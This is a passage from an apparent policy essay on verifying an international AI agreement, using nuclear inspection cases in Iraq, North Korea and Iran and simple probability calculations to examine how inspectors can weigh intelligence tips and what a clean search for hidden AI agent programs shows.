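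Inspectors can track how often each government's tips prove correct, even if they give the government no feedback. If 4 of a government's last 20 tips proved correct, its next tip probably has about a one in five chance of being correct, however confident the government sounds.

The most useful tip UNMOVIC received led it to a stash of documents at a private home. The discovery fitted earlier intelligence suggesting that Iraq was hiding its archives in farmhouses. But in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, Blix left open whether the stash was part of such an effort or a scientist had simply taken work home, and he pointed out that the inspectors never found a second one.

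Unlike intelligence agencies, inspectors could also question the Iraqis directly. The CIA believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, and an American army centre told it that ground-launched rockets did not need tubes of such high quality. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former inspector's account, reports that the centre apparently did not know Iraq was copying a foreign rocket for which the tubes were suitable. IAEA inspectors studied small rockets, questioned the Iraqis and gained access to their whole rocket program. UNMOVIC made 731 inspections in less than four months and found no stocks of forbidden weapons, but the American government did not wait for it to finish.

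### North Korea's waste sites

The United Nations' *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* explains that the IAEA began to use purchasing patterns, satellite images and governments' intelligence after its failure in Iraq. The first big test was North Korea, where IAEA inspectors arrived in June 1992 and at first got good cooperation. They found discrepancies between their results and North Korea's declaration, which the IAEA thought normal because states often make mistakes in their reports. But some large discrepancies remained after months of questions, and the IAEA's analysis suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium.

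On February 9, 1993, the agency asked to visit two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that it had reason to think held nuclear waste. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies them as an old dump and a building next to the plant that separated plutonium. Waste from the plant could show how much plutonium North Korea had really made. North Korea refused the visit. Later that month the agency showed its Board of Governors, the member states that supervise it, American satellite photographs in which North Korea appeared to be disguising the sites. On April 1 the Board declared North Korea in breach of its agreement.

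North Korea objected that the United States had "masterminded" the affair, according to a statement circulated by the IAEA. The charge was weaker than Iraq's because the agency had first become suspicious because of its own measurements, and it used the photographs to decide where to look for an explanation. Chemical analysis and satellite photography go wrong for different reasons, so together they were fairly strong evidence. The Board did not have to decide whether North Korea had a bomb. The title of the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* refers only to non-compliance and to the agency's "inability to verify" that no material had gone missing. The agency won the argument, but its inspectors still did not get into either site.

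### Iran's disputed documents

In Iran's case the intelligence came first, which made it much harder to use. In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA documents that had reportedly come from a laptop smuggled out of the country. They seemed to describe tests of high explosives, a plan for converting uranium, and work on fitting a nuclear warhead to a missile. Iran agreed that some of the people and organisations named were real but called the documents forgeries. It also complained that it could not respond to documents it did not have. This was partly justified, because the agency held much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies.

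Without originals, inspectors could not test the ink or paper, so they checked whether the documents agreed with one another about technical details, people and dates. They then compared the documents with Iran's statements, the agency's inquiries and information from more than ten countries. In November 2011 the agency judged the information credible overall. Russia dismissed the resulting report as a politically slanted collection of old facts.

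The test was sensible but not conclusive. A skilled forger would also make documents consistent, and some of the ten countries may have relied on the same source. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003 and had done some work after that. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

A later tip was easier to settle because inspectors could test it without having to trust its source. In 2018 Israel publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared.

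On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, partly because Iran had not explained such traces. Russia and China voted against the finding. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites on June 22. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks and suspended cooperation with it. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones, and war resumed in 2026. Inspectors can lose access even after a careful finding if the accused believes that it will lead to an attack.

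### Handling a tip

These cases suggest that inspectors should treat a tip as a reason to investigate, and look for evidence of another kind before accusing anyone. If a government's tip has a likelihood ratio of 4, it raises a 1% prior to about 4%. That is above the 2% threshold guessed earlier for an inspection, but far below the 75% guessed for closure. The inspectors' final finding should hold even without the tip. That way the judgment is their own, as long as they also have their own staff, money and analysts.

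It is hard to protect a source while giving the accused a fair chance to answer, as Iran's case showed. Inspectors can often turn a tip into a question they could have asked without it. For example, if an intercepted message mentions 60 servers on an undeclared floor, they can ask the company for its delivery records and a tour of the building without revealing the message. If they can't turn a tip into such a question, it may still help them choose whom to visit, but they should keep it out of their findings.

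The company also needs time to answer properly. It should see the evidence against it, except anything that identifies a source, and be able to call its own experts. Iraq's aluminium tubes, for example, looked much less suspicious once someone asked whether they could be for rockets.

### An AI agency that relies on its members' spies

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, member states' intelligence services and police would find existing AI chips by combining their own information with supply records, data on power use, whistleblower reports and inspections prompted by suspicion. A technical body would coordinate the work, but the treaty would also support separate efforts by the United States and China to check on each other.

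Under the draft treaty, the United States and China, the two most likely suspects, would be the first members of the council in charge, whereas Iraq had no seat on the Security Council when it was under suspicion. Explaining an American tip about a Chinese laboratory to the council would mean explaining it to China. The technical staff would therefore need to receive tips in confidence and order visits without giving reasons. Governments might accept this more easily if each country had a yearly limit on such visits. New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year, although only at declared sites.

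Panda and McKeon warn that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian programs within a country stay civilian, while parties to arms control treaties check on each other. The draft treaty would do both, so it would need an independent staff to judge companies and a way for two rivals to confirm each other's good faith. The second task gives both rivals a reason to withhold their best intelligence.

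*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives intelligence a smaller role, as one of six largely separate ways to check compliance, alongside interviews, whistleblowers, security features in chips, and two kinds of monitoring device. It notes that a country can gather intelligence without anyone's permission, but that doing so is adversarial, hard for third parties to verify and of unclear effectiveness. The other five methods would make a planted tip less dangerous. However, the most technical methods still need a lot of research, and the study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. A small agent program would fall outside that scope, and inspectors might have almost nothing but tips.

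Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. The Board treated North Korea's refusal much the same way. For AI, this seems fairer than treating a refusal as proof of hidden agents, since innocent companies may also refuse.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026) considers how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. This is especially important for tips, since inspectors can check a claim about named accounts more easily than a general charge of building agents. The paper also calls for research on verification tools that both countries trust. If Chinese engineers had helped design a monitoring device and could take it apart, they would have less reason to fear another hidden antenna.

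### Accusing a rival in public

A government can also bypass inspectors and make its accusation public. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

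Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes one American official as saying that the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The two sides disagreed more about whether distillation was wrong and how much it mattered than about what had happened. No neutral body could examine the American companies' records of who had used their models, or ask the Chinese companies what they had trained on.

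A public charge about agents would probably go the same way. The accused country could say that its company makes tools, that American companies train models the same way, and that the accuser wants to hold back a competitor. All three claims might be true of an innocent company, but a guilty one would make them too. An agreed definition and a body that both sides had accepted beforehand would give other governments a better basis for judging the charge than their alliances, though they would not end such disputes.

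### Checking a tip about agents

Suppose a government passes inspectors a claim that the translation company has a team running agents on another floor. Depending on the details, the inspectors could make several checks, each of which would expose something the company has good reason to hide.

| Tip | What inspectors could check | Secrets at risk | A narrower check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named accounts run jobs that nobody approved | Access and approval logs | Customers' names and data | Show only the account, time and approver of each job |
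| The company trains on long unsupervised tasks | Practice environments and scoring rules | Training methods and product plans | Read a random sample on site and take no copies |
| The model can do far more than the company declared | The model's behaviour on agreed tests | The model's weights | Run the tests on a sealed computer that releases only the scores |
| There are undeclared servers on another floor | The room, the chips and their power use | Total computing capacity | Confirm only whether the chips match the declaration |

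The narrower checks are also easier to cheat. For example, a company could invent an approver's name for each job, so inspectors might pick 20 jobs and ask the people named what they had approved. If their answers didn't match the logs, the inspectors would have grounds to see more.

Kay remarked that anyone able to dismantle a weapons laboratory must have worked in one or know how to build one. Similarly, the people best able to recognise a hidden agent program will often have worked for a competitor and may return to one. An agency could bar inspectors from returning to the industry for a year or two, or let the company object to particular inspectors, though Iraq's objections to American inspectors show how a suspect could abuse that right.

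Inspectors would need to act faster than they did in Iraq. Iraq's calutron magnets weighed about 40 tons each, and moving them took cranes and a convoy that a satellite could follow. A company could copy its model to another building and delete the original in the time it takes inspectors to enter the site. Blix wanted the power to "freeze" a site so that nobody could change or remove anything. To protect software records in a similar way, a company could send the agency a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents but no longer matches if anyone edits them. This would catch later tampering, but not entries that were false from the start, and the company would send no fingerprints for a hidden site.

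Inspectors could also give away their source by making requests that are too specific. If they ask for exactly the eleven accounts that an informant named, the company can work out who knew about all eleven. Asking for 66 accounts that include the eleven would protect the informant better, but the company would have to open six times as many records to outsiders.

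## What finding nothing shows

Suppose inspectors visit the translation company, read its logs, count its chips, question its staff and find no sign of agents. This result is reassuring only if they would probably have found an agent program if the company had one.

Let *p* be the probability of a program before the search, and *d* the probability that the search would find a program if one existed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a program is:

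*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10%, 100 of every 1,000 companies like this one have a program. A search with a *d* of 90% finds 90 of those programs and misses 10. That leaves 910 companies with a clean result, and 10 of them, or about 1%, have a program. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a program from 10% to about 1%. If *d* is 50%, the probability falls only to about 5%, and if *d* is 10%, it falls only to about 9%.

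The formula assumes that the search never flags an innocent company. If the 90% search wrongly flagged 30% of innocent companies, a clean result would leave a 1.6% chance of an undeclared program instead of 1.1%, because fewer innocent companies would get a clean result.

Clearing a whole country is much harder than clearing one company. Suppose 300 organisations each have a 1% chance of running a program, and a search with a *d* of 90% finds nothing at any of them. The chance for each falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one has a program is still about 26%.

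### Searching again

If every search had an independent 50% chance of finding a program, five clean searches would reduce a 10% probability that one exists to 0.3%. But searches often fail for the same reason. A program that runs abroad on chips rented in another company's name will escape every inspection of the head office. In the last column of the table, one program in five is beyond the reach of every method. The first search still finds half of all programs, but later searches can find only the remaining programs that are within reach.

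| Clean searches | Searches independent | One program in five out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.2% |

The probability in the last column never falls below about 2%, and only a method that can reach the remaining programs would lower it.

Uncertainty about *d* has a similar effect. If analysts think *d* is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, one clean search lowers the probability that a program exists to 5.3%, the same as if *d* were known to be 50%. A second clean search lowers it only to 4.4%, instead of 2.7%, because if a program exists and the first search missed it, *d* is probably 10%.

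No formula can settle how low the probability has to be. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismograph readings did not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Suppose there were 20 ambiguous tremors a year and one was an illegal test. Three random inspections would have a 15% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35% chance. Daley argues that both inspection quotas were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

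### Iraq's missing weapons

UNMOVIC's inspectors found no stocks of forbidden weapons in Iraq in 2002–03, but this hardly changed the official view in Washington or London. The Butler Review, as quoted by Global Policy Forum, expressed surprise that neither policymakers nor intelligence agencies re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003, as the inspectors' generally negative results became clear.

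The formula suggests that the inspections could justify only a modest change in the estimate. Suppose an official was 90% sure that Iraq had the weapons, and thought inspectors had an independent 20% chance of finding them each month. Four months without a find should have lowered the estimate to 79%, and a full year to 38%. Another eight months of inspections would have been much more informative than the first four, provided that the later searches did not keep failing for the same reason.

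Officials could answer that Iraq was good at hiding things, meaning that *d* was low. That may be a fair argument before a search, but it is too convenient afterwards. Anyone who would have taken a discovery as proof of the weapons must count finding nothing as at least some evidence against them. Analysts should write down their estimate of *d* before the search starts, so that nobody can lower it after an unwelcome result.

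The starting estimate was also at fault. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the unclassified American assessments were fairly reasonable until the October 2002 estimate. Early that year, the agencies had agreed that the Gulf War, UN inspections and later military action had destroyed most of Iraq's chemical and biological capability. Inspectors had been out of Iraq since 1998, so their absence does not explain why the assessments suddenly became worse.

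A search that finds nothing should also count against the sources who said there was something to find. If an informant names five warehouses and all five are empty, analysts should have less confidence in the informant's sixth tip, as well as in the existence of the weapons. This was Butler's complaint about the quality of the intelligence.

High estimates fall slowly even when the search is good. openDemocracy reports that in July 2004, after more than a year of occupation, Butler still thought only "a rash person" would rule out later discoveries. An official who began at 90% and believed the occupiers' search had a 99% chance of finding any weapons that existed would by then have been down to 8%, which is low enough to stop planning around the weapons.

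### The IAEA's broader conclusion

The IAEA has to make statements about absence every year. Its strongest, the "broader conclusion", covers undeclared nuclear material as well as declared. To receive it, a state must have in force both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material under inspection, and an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places.

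The IAEA's conclusion is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The finding behind it is more cautious. Inspectors must have seen no sign that the state diverted declared material, and "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities" (IAEA, 2025). Drawing the conclusion from this finding is reasonable only if inspectors would probably have seen an indication had there been something to find. The wording includes no probability, so readers have to trust the agency's judgment.

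The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 137 had both agreements and 75 received the broader conclusion, including Morocco for the first time. For 61 others with both agreements, the agency could vouch only for declared material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that in 2025, 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation. A state can therefore sign both agreements, give no indication of wrongdoing and still wait years for the broader conclusion.

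Ukraine's case shows that the agency needs more than finding nothing of concern to reach its broader conclusion. In 2025 it found nothing in Ukraine that raised a proliferation concern, and it could still reach a conclusion about declared material. But it again withheld the broader conclusion because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept it from verifying some of that material. For Iran, it could not reach even the narrower conclusion about material declared at several sites. The agency's Board noted this in a resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (IAEA, 2026).

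The IAEA draws no conclusion about some states with little nuclear material. These states have an old form of agreement that suspends their duty to give the agency an initial report on their material. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion. In the formula, *d* is too low for a clean result to mean much, and the agency would rather say nothing than make a statement that might sound reassuring.

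An AI agency could copy this system, but it would have a harder time showing that no undeclared work exists, because an agent program needs no special material like enriched uranium.

### How much a search can rule out at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors can watch each known chip whatever the limit is, and only a few companies make the parts for new ones, but the smaller a hidden site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

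They judge that sites nobody has tried to conceal are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They think nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure is based on one piece of open research, Clymer's satellite classifier, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Power records don't solve the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 MW, roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents need. A search for sites that large would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and a 0.1 MW site can fit in a 12-metre container.

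They do not turn these judgments into probabilities. The values of *d* below are guesses for a program that tries to hide, and the last column again uses a starting probability of 10%.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Guess at *d* | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 9% |
| 100 | 5% | 9.5% |

Finding nothing can also nearly rule out a large program while barely changing the chance of a small one. Suppose the 10% consists of a 2% chance of a large program, such as a big secret data center, and an 8% chance of a small one, such as a hundred chips in a back room. If a search finds 90% of large programs and 10% of small ones, finding nothing lowers the total only to 7.6%, but the large program's share of it falls from a fifth to about 3%.

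A violator could divide a large project among small sites, but each extra site is another chance to be caught. If 200,000 H100-equivalents were spread over 200 sites, and a search had an independent 2% chance of finding each site, the search would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. The chance would be lower if all the sites used the same successful disguise.

### What China might hide

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a research group called the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, and gives a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside this range. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement starts and that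 both countries act competently.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. For comparison, Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 into China by the end of 2025.

The estimate describes what China could hide from a government that waits for unambiguous evidence. American analysts might still have weaker signs, such as customs records that do not add up, an unexplained substation and a nervous supplier. None would prove a violation, but together they could raise the probability of one enough to justify an inspection. A government that combined such signs well might therefore notice a smaller diversion.

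### Whether a small hidden project would matter

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, thinks an agreement could succeed even if inspectors missed many chips. In a defence of MIRI's draft treaty, one member of its governance team guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but expects that number to fall because chips wear out and inspectors would track new ones from the factory.

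The rest of MIRI's argument concerns researchers, training code and punishment. A hidden project needs researchers, and the author guesses that if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its present rate. A government could keep track of that many people. The treaty would also require developers to report the code for any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so inspectors could see whether anyone was testing an unapproved method on monitored chips. Governments that feared extinction would also threaten severe punishment, up to destroying a violator's data centers, which should deter most cheating.

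The number of chips still looks too high. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three days, whereas the 16 chips the treaty lets anyone own would need about five years. Even the low end of MIRI's guess would be enough to break the treaty's central rule a hundred times a year. The argument therefore depends on the controls on researchers, and MIRI admits that it has not settled on a definition of the research it wants to restrict. It also expects verification to become harder once AI systems can do the research themselves.

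The AI Futures Project is reassured by how small a share of the world's computing power a hidden project would have. In the branch of its scenario where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, one four-hundredth of the world total. The group thinks computing drives progress, so it expects such a project to advance very slowly. Its plan deliberately lets declared developers advance more by adding chips than by finding better algorithms, because a hidden project could also use published algorithms but not chips in monitored buildings.

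In a discussion of the plan that includes replies from the AI Futures Project, one critic argues that restricting large data centers would achieve little, because researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing.

MIRI's evidence seems to favour the critic, since about two-thirds of the recent innovations in one study needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. But counting innovations doesn't measure progress, because ten small improvements might matter less than one that works only on a huge cluster. If so, both figures could be right. Whether a hidden project of 10,000 chips is dangerous depends largely on which improvements it needs.

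That dispute is about superintelligence. Under a tools-only rule, a company that turns a published model into an agent on 100 chips has broken the law, whether or not this endangers the world. An agency enforcing the rule against programs that small could infer little from satellite searches that found nothing, so it would have to rely on people with access to the work.

### Looking harder at declared sites

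Inspectors can raise *d* a great deal where a developer lets them in, for example by using chip accounts. Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2040*, warn that their basic accounting method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. Their estimate of a 6% error assumes stronger auditing. At a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents, 6% would be 30,000, enough for hundreds of small agent programs. Inspectors could use the accounts to confirm that a company had not turned over most of its chips to forbidden work, but not to rule out a small program.

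Better monitoring of what chips are doing would help, but the tools are not ready, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. A treaty signed today to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites.

Interviews are more likely to expose larger programs. If each person who knows of a program has an independent 10% chance of revealing it when interviewed, three interviews have a 27% chance of exposing it and ten have a 65% chance. The real figures would be lower because colleagues who share a loyalty or a fear of prosecution don't act independently. Inspectors also have to know whom to interview. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number to list, but a group adapting an open-weight model might include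 none of them.

Resident assessors would see more than visiting ones. MIRI points out that every American nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors, and suggests a similar arrangement for AI. If a treaty turned OpenAI into a company that only built products from existing models, a few American and Chinese auditors could stay on site to check that it did no forbidden research. AI companies already let outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test some of their models before release.

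Such tests look for risks in systems the companies build openly. Resident assessors could also notice unexplained jobs or a team whose work no one will discuss, but only at the company that let them in.

Suppose 70% of agent programs would be at declared sites and 30% elsewhere. If ordinary inspections find half of the first group and a fifth of the second, *d* is 41%, and a clean result lowers a 10% probability that a program exists to about 6%. If resident assessors raised detection at declared sites to 95%, *d* would be about 73%, and a clean result would lower the probability to about 3%. Nearly nine-tenths of that 3% would come from possible programs elsewhere, so sending more assessors to the declared sites would achieve little.

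Violators would also react. If half of those who would have used declared sites moved their programs elsewhere, finding nothing would again leave an almost 6% probability that an undeclared program exists. Moving is difficult, though, and some would give up instead, which would lower the probability before anyone searched. Resident assessors are therefore most useful alongside efforts to trace chips and protect informants outside the declared companies.

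### Wording a statement of absence

An agency that finds nothing should say how large a program it could have found, where it looked and over what period. It would claim too much by saying that no agent program exists, but saying only that it has no evidence of one is nearly useless, because an agency that had never looked could say the same.

The IAEA's practice suggests different statements for different amounts of access:

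| What inspectors could examine | What the agency could say |
|---|---|
| Declared sites, and enough outside them to find most programs | "We found no indication of an undeclared agent program above this size." |
| Declared sites only | "We found only permitted work at the declared sites." |
| Too little to judge either | "We cannot draw a conclusion." |

The agency should report refusals separately from clean results. If a company opened nine buildings and kept the tenth closed, the statement should mention the tenth, even if the company had a good reason. An average *d* for all ten would hide the refusal, which is more useful to know about than the nine clean results.

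Numbers would make the statement easier to challenge. For the company with resident assessors, the agency might write: "We searched from January to June 2027 and found no sign of an agent program. We think we had a 95% chance of finding one at the declared sites and a 20% chance of finding one elsewhere. We now put the probability of a program at about 3%, down from 10%." Someone who thought the 20% was too high could substitute 5% and get 3.4%, so the disagreement hardly matters in this case.

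The statement also needs an expiry date. If companies of this kind had a 2% chance of starting a program each year, the 3% would rise to about 5% after a year, even if no new sign appeared.
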